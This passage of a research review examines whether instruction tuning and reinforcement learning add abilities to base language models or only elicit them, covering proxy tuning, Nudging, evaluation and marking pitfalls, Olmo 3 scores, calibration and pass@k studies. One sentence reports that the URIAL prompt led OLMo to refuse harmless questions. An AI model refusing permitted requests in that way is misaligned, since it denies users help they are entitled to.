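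Liu and colleagues applied the tuning of Llama 2 7B to the 70B base model and reported that this closed 88 percent of the gap to the official 70B chat model on average, though the results varied widely by task. On open-ended instructions, the base model's win rate rose from 3.7 to 88.0 percent, close to the chat model's 90.4. On TruthfulQA's open questions, the base model with the applied tuning scored 85.1 percent, above the chat model's 79.6. On the mathematics problems of GSM8K, it rose only from 9.6 to 32.0 percent, little more than half of the way to the chat model's 51.8.

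In the solutions, the method changed the left side of equations, which sets up the calculation, more than twice as much as the right side, which gives the result. The researchers take this as a sign that tuning mainly affects reasoning and style, which is a weaker claim than saying it affects only style.

Liu and colleagues also showed that the method can transfer knowledge. They used a small model trained on recent news articles to adjust GPT-3.5, whose data ended in 2021, and its accuracy on questions about recent news rose from 54.2 to 56.5 percent. When they used a 7B model trained extensively on code, the 13B base model's score on a programming test rose from 33.7 to 65.7 percent, but the 7B model scored 68.9 percent by itself. An improvement over the base model is therefore not enough to show that the ability was latent in it. The combination should also beat the small tuned model,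 as it did on GSM8K, where the 7B chat model scored 23.0 percent.

Mitchell and colleagues used the formula in both directions to separate the effect of model size in pre-training from its effect in tuning. They combined a large base model with the changes from tuning a small one, and a small base model with the changes from tuning a large one. They did this in three model families and used GPT-4 to judge the answers. A larger pre-trained model mainly improved accuracy, while tuning at a larger scale mainly improved helpfulness. The large base model with small-scale tuning achieved nearly 70 percent of the accuracy gain of a fully tuned large model.

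"Larger scale" here refers to the size of the tuned model, not the amount of tuning data. If tuning taught only a fixed style, a small model should learn it about as well as a large one, so the gain in helpfulness suggests that tuning teaches something more demanding. The accuracy judgments are also noisy, since GPT-4 and human checkers agreed only 61 percent of the time on whether an answer contained any factual error. When the researchers reviewed a sample of the disagreements, however, they usually sided with GPT-4.

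### A few words from a smaller model

*Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) combines the models more simply. The large base model writes until the probability of its most likely next token falls below a threshold, usually 30 or 40 percent. A small tuned model then writes one word, and the base model continues from there. The method depends on the base model tending to be uncertain where tuning changes its output. When the researchers repeated the ranking method of Lin and colleagues, the base model gave its first choice a probability below 50 percent at more than 80 percent of the shifted positions, but at only 11 percent of all positions.

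In one test problem, 39 girls and 4 boys try out for a basketball team, 26 are called back, and the model must find how many didn't make the cut. Llama 2 70B immediately answered 21. When the smaller model supplied openings such as "Sure, I'd" and later "So, let's", Llama 2 70B worked through the problem and reached the correct answer, 17. In most tests the smaller model contributed about a tenth of the tokens. The scores below are averages over 11 tests of knowledge and reasoning.

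| Large base model and small tuned model | Large base alone | Small tuned alone | Nudging | Large model, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 70B and 7B | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma 2, 27B and 2B | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo, 7B and 1B | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

The small model could supply answers as well as style, because a base model is also uncertain when it doesn't know a fact. The best evidence against this comes from tasks that the small model does poorly on. When asked to join the last letters of several words, Gemma 2 27B alone solved 6.7 percent of the problems and the 2B tuned model solved 4.7 percent, but together they solved 86.0 percent. Fei and colleagues also paired Gemma 2 27B with Llama 2 7B Chat, which solved 25.5 percent of GSM8K alone, and the pair solved 65.3 percent. The smaller model could hardly have provided solutions that it couldn't find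 itself, so most of the mathematical ability must have been in the base model. The official tuned version of Gemma 2 27B still did better on GSM8K, at 85.4 percent.

Nudging also beat URIAL by 10 to 25 points on these 11 tests, though the two scored about equally on open-ended requests. This supports the suspicion that results from a fixed prompt understate what a base model can do. The URIAL prompt also led OLMo to refuse harmless questions.

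Fei and colleagues found almost no benefit from taking the extra words from a larger tuned model. This seems to conflict with the gain in helpfulness that Mitchell and colleagues saw, but the two groups measured different things. A few words may be enough to start a base model on a problem with a definite answer, while judging what a user would find useful may depend more on the tuned model's size.

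### Base models that have already seen instructions

The main objection to all of these experiments is that the "untuned" models may already have had a kind of tuning, because developers now put a lot of instruction data into pre-training and mid-training. Web pages collected since late 2022 can also contain answers written by ChatGPT. The models' ability to act as assistants would still predate instruction tuning, but it might not have come from ordinary text.

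The problem is most serious for Qwen2.5, which is popular in recent experiments. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested base models on questions with and without a chat layout. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with the layout, but the Qwen2.5 models did best without it, attempting every question. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) attributes the Qwen2.5 models' ability to follow instructions, and their tendency to check their own work, to the large amount of synthetic data in their pre-training.

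Older models partly control for the possibility that a base model was trained on other models' output. The first LLaMA models, which Zhou and colleagues tuned to make LIMA and Mitchell and colleagues included among their three model families, used data from before ChatGPT's release. It is less certain that the training data for Llama 2 and Mistral, which Lin and colleagues relied on, was free of such output. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) warns that nobody can rule it out for more recent Llama and Mistral base models.

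Hewitt and colleagues addressed the objection most directly, by repeating their training experiments on a February 2024 version of OLMo 7B whose developers had not intentionally included any instruction data. After training on responses alone, its win rate was almost the same as Llama 2's. The web pages in its pre-training data could still have contained some instructions and chatbot answers, but probably far fewer than a current base model's training data contains.

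The evidence from OLMo mostly covers everyday requests. On harder tasks the model was weak under every method, and even with Nudging it solved only 24.2 percent of GSM8K and none of the last-letter puzzles. Experiments on advanced reasoning tend to use newer models. For example, *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (2025) applies the same kind of formula to Qwen2.5-32B, with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model as the guide, and reports a relative gain of 21.5 percent on six tests. The large model's weights didn't change, but its pre-training had probably included many examples of worked reasoning.

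## Comparisons of base and tuned models on the same tests

Researchers can test what tuning adds more directly by giving a base model and its tuned version the same test. OpenAI did this for GPT-4 in its 2023 technical report. The model's average score on a set of exams was almost the same before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, but its probabilities became a worse guide to whether its answers were right. The exam result fits the view that post-training adds little ability, though an average can stay level while some abilities improve and others decline. More recent comparisons have produced conflicting results, partly because of how researchers ran the tests.

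### How a correct answer can score zero

Suppose a test problem is to find how many pens Lena has left after she buys four boxes of 12 and gives away nine. The base model writes that 4 × 12 = 48 and 48 − 9 = 39. Then, because worksheets usually continue with another problem, it adds one about Tom, who loses 6 of his 15 marbles, and solves that too. The tuned model does the same calculation, ends with four hash symbols and the answer, 39, in the format of GSM8K solutions, and stops. A marking program has to find the answer in each text, so the score depends on the rule it uses to do so.

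| Rule for finding the answer | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| The last number in the text | 9, wrong | 39, right |
| The number after four hash symbols | none, wrong | 39, right |
| The last number before any new problem | 39, right | 39, right |

If the base model runs on like this every time, it scores zero under the first two rules even though it solved every problem.

A few solved examples in the prompt usually show a base model how to lay out an answer and where to end it. A tuned model has normally learned both already, so a test without examples tends to favour it. But the examples may also show the model part of the method for solving the problems.

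The chat template causes a similar difficulty, since the base model may never have seen it. One option is to test a tuned model both with and without the template. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) did this with Alibaba's tuned Qwen-3 models, which gave reasonable output either way.

Their experiments also show that a tuned model can fail a test even when it has the knowledge the test seems to require. One prompt read "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", and the researchers checked whether the next word was "is" or "are". The smallest models failed when the answer was "is". Yet when the researchers supplied the verb, these models almost always gave the right number, even if that meant writing "there are 1 dog". They could subtract, but they didn't use the result when choosing the verb.

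Researchers can score a model from its probabilities instead of marking written answers. Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* to test what models know about the US population. For a question such as whether a person aged 16 has ever used marijuana, they labelled the possible answers A and B and looked up the probability of each letter as the next token. In their example, the letter for "yes" has a probability of 0.01 and the letter for "no" has 0.03, with the remaining 0.96 on other tokens. Dividing 0.01 by the two letters' total of 0.04 gives "yes" a probability of 25 percent. This method can give a meaningful score even to a base model that would hardly ever reply with a letter. The researchers also averaged over different orders of the answers, because some models favour a particular position.

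Changing how answers are marked does not help a base model when the test itself rewards format. IFEval checks whether an answer obeys instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit, and in AlpacaEval a language model picks the better of two answers. A base model is likely to do badly on both, regardless of its other abilities.

### Olmo 3's scores at each stage

Ettinger and colleagues published test scores for Olmo 3 at each stage of training. The table gives results for the 32B models. "Final" means Olmo 3.1, after preference training and reinforcement learning. PopQA tests recall of facts. IFBench is similar to IFEval, but the developers deliberately did not use it during development.

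| Test | After pre-training | After mid-training | Finished base | Think, instruction-tuned | Think, final | Instruct, instruction-tuned | Instruct, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 71.7 | 76.9 | 76.2 | 85.3 | 86.4 | 79.0 | 80.9 |
| PopQA | – | – | – | 33.1 | 30.9 | 23.7 | 25.0 |
| MATH | 26.7 | 46.9 | 42.9 | 95.6 | 96.2 | 74.4 | 93.4 |
| AIME 2024 | – | – | – | 73.5 | 80.6 | 12.7 | 67.8 |
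| IFEval | – | – | – | 83.9 | 93.8 | 87.7 | 88.8 |
| IFBench | – | – | – | 37.0 | 68.1 | 29.7 | 39.7 |

The finished base model's scores can't be compared directly with those of the tuned models. The developers used one set of tests for base models and another for tuned ones, and the procedure differs even for tests that appear in both sets. On MMLU, for example, the base model only had to choose among the listed options, while the tuned models could first write up to 32,768 tokens of reasoning.

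Before instruction tuning, mid-training also raised the MATH score by 20 points, and the long-context phase then lowered it by 4. Anyone who compared the tuned model with the model right after pre-training would wrongly credit that gain to tuning.

### Factual knowledge

The MMLU scores suggest that instruction tuning added few facts. At 7B, the finished base model scored 66.9, Instruct scored 67.1, and Think scored 74.9. At 32B, Instruct gained about 3 points over the base and Think gained about 9. If tuning had mainly taught facts, it would be unclear why Think, which reasons at length, gained so much more than Instruct. More likely, reasoning helps a model apply what it knows, for instance by ruling out wrong options or doing a calculation in several steps. Tuning seems to elicit knowledge through a better way of answering, although that way of answering may itself be partly new.

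PopQA leaves less room for reasoning, but gains and losses of facts don't easily explain its scores. In all four models (Think and Instruct, at 7B and 32B), preference training raised the score by 4 or 5 points, and reinforcement learning then lowered it by between 1 and 7. These changes are much larger than the typical difference between repeated runs of the test, which was about 0.2 points. Preference training is unlikely to have taught each model thousands of obscure facts. It may have changed how willing the models were to guess, or how much they wrote. The test marks a response correct if it contains the expected answer, so mentioning several possibilities raises the chance of a match. The later decline could be a real loss of knowledge or a return to shorter and more cautious answers, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

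Plečko and colleagues compared base and tuned models on 94 questions about how common something is in a particular group, such as diabetes among people of a given age and income. They used national surveys as the standard. Let $D$ be the average distance between a set of probabilities and the survey's. The score is

$$S = 100 \times \max\left(1 - \frac{D_{\text{model}}}{D_{\text{baseline}}},\; 0\right)$$

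where the baseline is either an even split between yes and no or the same yes-or-no answer for everyone, whichever comes closer. If the baseline is off by 20 points on average and the model by 18, the model scores 10. If the model is off by 21, it scores 0.

The tuned model did at least as well as its base model in each of the five families that had both versions. Tuning raised the score from zero on a number of questions. Less often, it lowered the score, as it did in some cases for DeepSeek and Gemma 3. The formula turns every negative result into zero, so it can hide both improvements and declines among models with very low scores. Most models scored low, and even the best open models averaged only 17 out of 100 on these questions with the letter method.

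That average rose to 33 when the researchers asked directly for a probability and listed ranges to choose from. This was a large increase with no change to the weights, but tuning two models on short life stories generated from the survey data brought only limited benefit. General instruction data is unlikely to have given the models more information about American health and spending than those stories did, so ordinary instruction tuning probably improved the results by helping the models use what they had already learned.

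### Reasoning

*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) compares eight pairs of base and tuned models with between 0.6 billion and a trillion parameters. A problem counted as solved if at least one of 20 answers was right, a measure known as pass@20. On GSM8K, when the models were told to reason step by step but given no solved examples, the base model beat the tuned one in seven of the eight pairs. With eight solved examples in the prompt, the base and tuned models won four pairs each. The table shows five of the pairs.

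| Model | Base, no examples | Tuned, no examples | Base, eight examples | Tuned, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 86.5% | 84.8% | 83.3% | 85.8% |
| Llama 3 3B | 56.7% | 61.9% | 73.9% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 97.7% | 67.0% | 96.2% | 97.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.8% | 58.2% | 95.4% | 91.5% |
| Kimi-K2, 1 trillion | 98.9% | 67.6% | 97.9% | 95.8% |

Munjal and colleagues interpret the result without examples as a sign that tuned models rely more on particular prompts than on their own reasoning. But the software generated answers differently for the two kinds of model. For a base model, it produced 20 different answers by starting each with a different first token and then continuing with the most probable token at every step. For a tuned model, it sampled 20 times at a temperature of 0.05. At that temperature the model nearly always picks its most probable token, so it mostly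 repeated the same answer.

This strongly affects pass@20. A model that solves a problem one time in ten has a $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 88 percent, chance of solving it at least once in 20 independent attempts. If all 20 answers are the same, its chance is 10 percent. Answers that differ in their first token aren't fully independent, so the real advantage is smaller, but it always favours the base model. Munjal and colleagues say they left identical sampling for future work.

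The researchers also marked the base and tuned models differently. A second language model read each base model's text, extracted the first final answer it found and ignored any later ones. The tuned models had to return their reasoning and answer in JSON, a strict data format in which one missing bracket can make the whole reply unreadable. The researchers had to use a program to repair faulty replies.

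Without examples, the largest tuned models probably lost points because many of their answers were not in the form that the marking program required, rather than because of poor reasoning. The tuned Kimi-K2 scored 17 points lower than the tuned Qwen3 0.6B, a model more than a thousand times smaller. The five largest tuned models all scored between 58 and 70 percent without examples and above 91 percent with eight. Models of this size are unlikely to need eight examples before they can solve a third of these school problems.

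Marking had a large effect on harder problems too. On 500 problems from MATH, the base version of Qwen3 14B scored 10.8 points higher than the tuned version with one marking program and 0.8 points higher with another. On MATH problems altered so that memorised solutions would fail, the tuned version's score fell from 78.0 to 39.8 percent with one program and from 84.4 to 68.1 percent with the other. Checking by hand, the researchers found that one of the programs had rejected a correct fraction because the model had typeset it in a slightly different style.

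Munjal and colleagues also report that base models usually did better on MedCalc, a test of medical calculations, but their published tables appear to contain errors. Without examples, the base versions of two unrelated 3-billion-parameter models have the same score in six of seven categories. The eight figures for the base Qwen3 8B without an example are identical to those for the base Qwen3 0.6B with one. Varied guessing may explain some of the other results. The smallest base model scored 93 percent on questions about diagnosis and 5 percent on questions about dates, a gap that guessing would produce if diagnosis questions have few possible answers and date questions have many.

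Two conclusions hold despite these problems. First, large base models can reach a right answer to nearly every GSM8K problem in 20 varied attempts, which supports the view that tuning on such problems mainly makes an existing ability reliable. Second, small models gained a lot from tuning on MATH, even in a comparison that favored the base models. The base version of Llama 3 3B solved 29.0 percent of the 500 problems and the tuned version solved 67.2 percent. The gap was still 31 points with the other marking program. Because 20 varied attempts left most of the problems unsolved, it is less plausible that the base model already had the ability and tuning only brought it out, though a failure to extract some correct answers could explain part of the gap.

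Olmo 3 shows how much the kind of tuning matters. Its 32B Think and Instruct models descend from the same base, yet after instruction tuning Think scored 73.5 on AIME 2024 and Instruct scored 12.7. Preference training then raised Instruct's score to 35.2, and reinforcement learning raised it to 67.8. Instruct's score after the first stage was therefore a poor measure of what later training could achieve. These figures don't show whether the later stages brought out reasoning the base model already had.

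### Instruction following

Instruction following improves with tuning almost by definition, and developers seldom test base models on it. Ettinger and colleagues give no IFEval score for the Olmo 3 base models, so their results can't show how much instruction tuning added. The experiments with short prompts and with responses alone showed that base models have some of this ability. But IFEval measures the narrower ability to meet exact requirements, and a model that understands a request can still write 130 words when the limit is 120.

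Practice seems to matter for following precise instructions. About 16 percent of the examples in the Think tuning set, some 356,000, train the model to do this. After instruction tuning, the 32B model scored 83.9 on IFEval but only 37.0 on IFBench. The model may have mostly learned the kinds of instruction it had practised, though IFBench may also be harder.

Preference training then lowered the Think model's IFEval score slightly, and reinforcement learning raised it to 89.0. Further reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1 raised it to 93.8 and increased the IFBench score from 47.6 to 68.1. The 20-point gain on IFBench, which the developers had set aside as a test, suggests that the model acquired a general skill of checking or controlling its output rather than only memorising a set of rules. It may instead have learned to apply an existing skill more consistently.

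Training that improves scores on such tests can make a model worse in other ways. When the developers used reinforcement learning only on instructions that a program can check, higher IFEval scores came with lower AlpacaEval scores. The loss in this case came from what the training rewarded, since training on a mixture of tasks, including some where a language model judged overall quality, gave similar IFEval scores and kept AlpacaEval scores high.

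### Writing style, context and diversity

Base models have their clearest advantage in style. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* gives models the first 500 words of human texts from many genres and compares their continuations with the real ones on six dimensions, which combine 67 features of grammar and vocabulary. One dimension runs from conversational to information-dense writing, and another measures how much a text resembles a story. To allow for normal variation, the benchmark divides the difference by a measure of how much the two halves of human texts differ.

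In English, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to the human texts. Its continuations differed from the real ones about as much as one half of a human text differs from the other. An older OpenAI base model, davinci-002, also did well. Most of the other models, nearly all of them tuned, shifted texts in the same directions, towards denser information and more explicit references. On some texts the tuned Llama 3.1 failed completely, writing continuations in almost the same style whatever the style of the original.

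The task of continuing a text suits base models, which needed no instruction to do it. Tuned models tended to respond to the text as a problem to solve, by summarising or rating it, so they needed an instruction to continue in the same style. That instruction also asked for at least 5,000 words, which may have affected the result. Giving GPT-3.5 Turbo the standing instructions from ChatGPT changed its style considerably without changing its weights. Some tuned models also matched the human style closely on particular dimensions. Tuning therefore changed the default style but may not have removed the ability to write in others.

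The advantage of base models did not carry over to Czech. Most of them produced no usable text, either repeating fragments or switching to English, and a tuned model, Claude 3 Opus, gave the best result. The tuned Llama 3.1 also failed in Czech, so tuning does not guarantee success.

A base model's tendency to continue from what it has just read also appears in a simpler test. In *Automatic or Controlled?*, Ren and Wang (2026) asked seven pairs of base and tuned models whether a noun named something living or nonliving. They presented each noun four times, with up to 15 other trials between repetitions, and measured the margin between the log-probabilities of the right and wrong answers. By the fourth presentation, the margin had grown by 5.0 to 6.9 in every base model, regardless of the gap between repetitions. With natural logarithms, a gain of 5 multiplies the odds of the right answer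 by about 150. Most tuned models gained less, and their gain tended to fade as the gap grew. The tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B became less likely to answer correctly.

Ren and Wang describe this as a shift from automatic to controlled processing, terms they take from psychology. A change in copying would explain much of it more simply. The prompt still contained the earlier answers, so a model could copy the one that had followed the same noun before. When the researchers replaced those answers with dots, the base models kept only about 15 percent of their gain. Tuning may have made the models less likely to copy from context. That is a disadvantage in this test but could be useful in a conversation, where a user often repeats a word because the first answer was wrong. Copying doesn't explain everything, since seven of the eight tuned models did worse on repeated nouns once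 the answers were gone.

A model can become less varied in its choice of words and still find right answers to more problems. Diversity is often measured by entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens and low when it puts most of it on a few. In Olmo 3, preference training lowered the 7B Think model's entropy, but the model solved more AIME problems when it had up to 32 attempts at each. This result compares a preference-trained model with an instruction-tuned one, so it doesn't show how either differs from the base model.

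### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if, among the answers to which it gives a probability of 70 percent, about 70 percent are right. OpenAI found that GPT-4's calibration was good after pre-training and worse after post-training. The training objectives suggest why this might happen. Take a set of questions with two possible answers, A and B, and suppose that A is right in a share $q$ of them and that nothing in the questions reveals which. If the model gives A the probability $p$, its expected next-token loss is

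$$-q \log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest when $p = q$. Pre-training therefore rewards a model for giving honest probabilities. In reinforcement learning that gives one point for each right answer, the expected reward is instead

$$qp + (1-q)(1-p)$$

and whenever $q$ is above one half, this keeps rising until $p$ reaches 1. With $q = 0.7$, moving $p$ from 0.7 to 0.99 raises the expected reward from 0.58 to 0.70, but it also raises the next-token loss from 0.88 to 2.0 bits. The same training step that earns more points makes the model badly overconfident.

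Training on human preferences can have a similar effect to rewarding right answers if people prefer confident replies. Marks and colleagues observed unequal coin tosses in Claude Sonnet 4.5, another case in which a tuned model's probabilities no longer match real frequencies. Instruction tuning keeps the next-token loss, so this argument applies mainly to the stages that follow it. Instruction tuning can still cause overconfidence if a model sees the same few answers too often.

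A model can become worse calibrated and still retain information about which of its answers are more likely to be correct. Suppose it gave 60 percent probability to its less reliable answers and 90 percent to its more reliable ones before tuning, and gives them 95 and 99 percent after tuning. The new figures are misleading, but they still rank the answers correctly, and a developer could correct them by checking how often each kind of answer is right. The information is lost only if the model gives both kinds the same probability.

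## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities the base model lacks

Reinforcement learning is the hardest test of the claim that later training only brings out what a model learned in pre-training. It uses few prompts and no example answers, but it can take far more computation than instruction tuning, and it produces the largest gains in reasoning. For example, it nearly doubled Olmo 3 Instruct 32B's score on AIME 2024.

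The way this training works gives some support to the claim, though. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, write the weight that training gives to answer $i$, called its advantage, as

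$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's reward, $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative one less probable. If two answers out of eight are right, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

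The model therefore has to solve a problem at least occasionally before training on it can help. It might still learn something from easier problems that lets it solve a harder one.

### Counting successes over many attempts

To find out whether training has extended a model's range or only made it more reliable, researchers compare pass@k before and after. This is the same measure as pass@20, but with any number of attempts $k$. Researchers generate $n$ answers to each problem, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, and count the $c$ correct ones. They then calculate the chance that $k$ answers drawn from the $n$ would include a correct one:

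$$\text{pass@}k = \text{average over problems of}\left[1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

On a hypothetical test of 100 problems, the base model has a 10 percent chance of solving each of 70 problems and no chance on the other 30. After reinforcement learning, the model has an 80 percent chance of solving each of 50 of those 70 problems and no chance on the other 50 in the test.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
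|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 40% |
| 2 | 13% | 48% |
| 12 | 50% | 50% |
| 256 | 70% | 50% |

The trained model is the better choice when the first attempt has to be right. But training has not enabled it to solve any new problems, and it can no longer solve 20 that the base model can. If training had added new abilities, the trained model should stay ahead no matter how many attempts both models get.

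### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, 2025) found the same crossing in real models. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 hard math problems and tested it on those problems and on 821 new ones from the same collection.

| Updates | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
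|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the useful gain came in the first 150 updates, during which pass@256 fell by less than one point. After that, the first-attempt score rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on new ones, while pass@256 on the new problems fell by more than 4. Much of the narrowing may therefore come from training too long on the same 2,000 problems.

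Yue and colleagues also tested models that other groups had trained from Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models. On all six mathematics tests, the base models matched the trained models within tens or hundreds of attempts. One trained model solved 19 AIME 2024 problems, and its base model solved those 19 and four more. The researchers concluded that the trained models' reasoning comes from the base model and is limited by it.

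One objection is that a model given many attempts can guess the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64 percent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to problems that a model had solved in fewer than 5 percent of its attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems that were easy to guess and one ambiguous case, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Lucky guesses therefore explain a few successes, about equally for both models.

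Programming is a more reliable check because a guess will hardly ever pass a set of tests, and the curves showed the same trend there. However, the starting models in the programming experiments had already been instruction-tuned or trained on a stronger model's solutions, so those results don't show what an untuned base model could do.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised the first-attempt score of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts, from 0.667 to 0.633. That drop amounts to one problem out of 30, and a test that small can make the loss look more certain than it is.

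### Longer training and wider search

Another objection to Yue and colleagues is that a few hundred updates may be too few for a model to learn anything new. In 2025, NVIDIA researchers introduced ProRL, short for prolonged reinforcement learning, which trains a model for thousands of updates on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and following precise instructions. They reported that it extended the range of problems a 1.5-billion-parameter model could solve, most of all on tasks where the starting model was weak.

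*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), four of whose authors helped develop ProRL, compares the second version of the ProRL model with its starting model question by question. Each model got between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per question, depending on the test. Out of about 3,400 questions, the ProRL model solved 48 that its starting model never did and failed 175 that its starting model had solved. Even two runs of the same model would disagree on some questions, since a model that solves a problem once in 8,192 attempts on average has only a 63 percent chance of solving it in any given 8,192. But chance would produce roughly as many gains as losses, so it can't explain more than three losses for every gain.

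The effect varied widely from puzzle to puzzle. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, the first version of the ProRL model was right 96 percent of the time on the first attempt, compared with 12 percent for the starting model, yet both solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, the ProRL model solved 28 percent on the first attempt and the starting model 4 percent, but after 1,024 attempts the ProRL model had solved 30 percent and the starting model 40 percent. The ProRL model kept its lead through the last attempt on three kinds of puzzle, including a larger version of graph colouring. ProRL's developers were therefore right that training can extend a model's range on some tasks, but across Wu and colleagues' whole set the losses were larger than the gains.

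Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Beyond*, measured only gains from training. They collected school-level competition problems that small open models had failed in 1,024 attempts, then gave the trained versions 1,024 attempts each. The two ProRL versions solved 7.8 and 9.6 percent of the problems that their starting model had failed, and the best model trained with reinforcement learning solved 21 percent. Even these figures may overstate the gains, because the starting model failed some of the problems only by bad luck and would probably solve a few in another 1,024 attempts.

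Two Qwen3 models trained on long solutions from a stronger model did much better, solving 59 and 66 percent of the problems their base models had failed. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the models trained with reinforcement learning started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which had already learned from a stronger model's solutions. Wu and colleagues made a closer comparison by training the same base model on the same mathematics dataset, once with reinforcement learning and once with instruction tuning. On Minerva, a test of quantitative problems, the model trained with reinforcement learning solved 40.8 percent with one attempt, and the instruction-tuned model solved 36.0 percent. With 256 attempts, the instruction-tuned model solved more, at 66.9 percent against 55.2. Training on worked solutions can show a model methods it would be very unlikely to find by itself.

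The limit may depend partly on how many answers the model tries for each problem during training. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) report in *BroRL* that ProRL's scores level off after about 3,000 updates. When they continued training from that point with 512 answers to each problem instead of 16, the mathematics scores began to rise again. If a model solves a problem once in 200 attempts, a group of 16 answers has an 8 percent chance of including a success to learn from, while a group of 512 has a 92 percent chance. The result shows that reinforcement learning could raise scores further than ProRL had, although higher scores alone don't establish whether the model can solve new kinds of problem.

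### Problems that the starting model never solves

A better test of acquisition uses a task that could not have appeared in the pre-training data. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, built one from Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players design factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a small programming language for the factories and wrote new puzzles, so neither the language nor the puzzles existed online. The prompt gave the starting model, the tuned 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, the language's rules. On one family of 100 test puzzles, the model failed all 128 attempts at each puzzle.

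Ordinary reinforcement learning failed too, because every answer earned zero. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. After about 100 updates the model fully solved less than 1 percent of the puzzles, but that was enough for the researchers to return to all-or-nothing rewards. Almost nothing changed for another 450 updates. Then the score rose abruptly, and by the end the model solved the whole family of puzzles.

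By any practical standard, the model had acquired an ability. A sceptic could argue that the right programs were already possible but very rare outputs. The model wrote about 350,000 programs during those 450 updates, far more than the 12,800 attempts in the initial test (128 at each of 100 puzzles), so it could have found a solution that the test was too small to detect. But Wu and colleagues point out that a language model gives every possible text some probability above zero. If any probability counts as an ability, no experiment could show that a model had gained one. It is more useful to ask whether the model can succeed within a practical number of attempts, and 128 per puzzle is already generous.

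The pieces of the solution may still have come from earlier training, since the model could already program and follow a set of rules. A second experiment by Sun and colleagues tested how far a model can combine skills it has practiced separately. They trained the model to write simulations of bouncing balls, with separate practice problems for features such as gravity, moving containers and several balls at once. On problems that combined two of these features, which were never combined in training, the model's success rate rose from almost zero to between 60 and 70 percent. It stayed near zero on problems that needed a different kind of insight, such as finding a starting position from which the ball repeats its path exactly. The success rate on a harder family of factory puzzles also stayed at zero throughout training, even with partial credit.

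Besides partial credit, easier training problems can help a model get past an initial score of zero. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), a model trained on a mix of easier and harder graphs learned to find paths through large graphs that the starting model couldn't solve. The paper suggests that the easy graphs teach skills, such as following a branch to its end and turning back, that make the model much more likely to solve a hard graph by chance.

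In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues found problems near the limit of what the model could solve, tuned it on a stronger model's solutions to 20 of them, and then applied GRPO. Across five starting models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Two of the three tests were AIME papers with 30 problems each, so four or five more solved problems on each paper would account for the whole gain. The stronger model's solutions also make it impossible to credit the gain to reinforcement learning alone. Still, the three rounds used only about 60 solutions in total, which can't have covered the methods for every newly solved problem.

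Two studies from 2026 report gains from reinforcement learning without a teacher's help. In *AuXSpec*, a 27-billion-parameter model writes formal conditions that a program's output must satisfy, which a computer checks by running them. With 256 attempts per problem, the model solved 96.3 percent of problems after reinforcement learning, compared with 85.7 percent for the instruction-tuned model it started from. It solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and failed one that the starting model solved. The gap narrowed from 13.0 points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, so the starting model might solve some of the 33 with more attempts.

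The evidence in *KARL* (2026) is weaker. The paper's agent answers questions by searching through documents, and after reinforcement learning its best result in two attempts was better than its starting model's best in sixteen. *KARL* presents this as learning beyond what the starting model knew, but sixteen attempts are too few to tell. In the invented example above, the trained model's two attempts also beat the base model's ten, even though training hadn't enabled it to solve any new problems.

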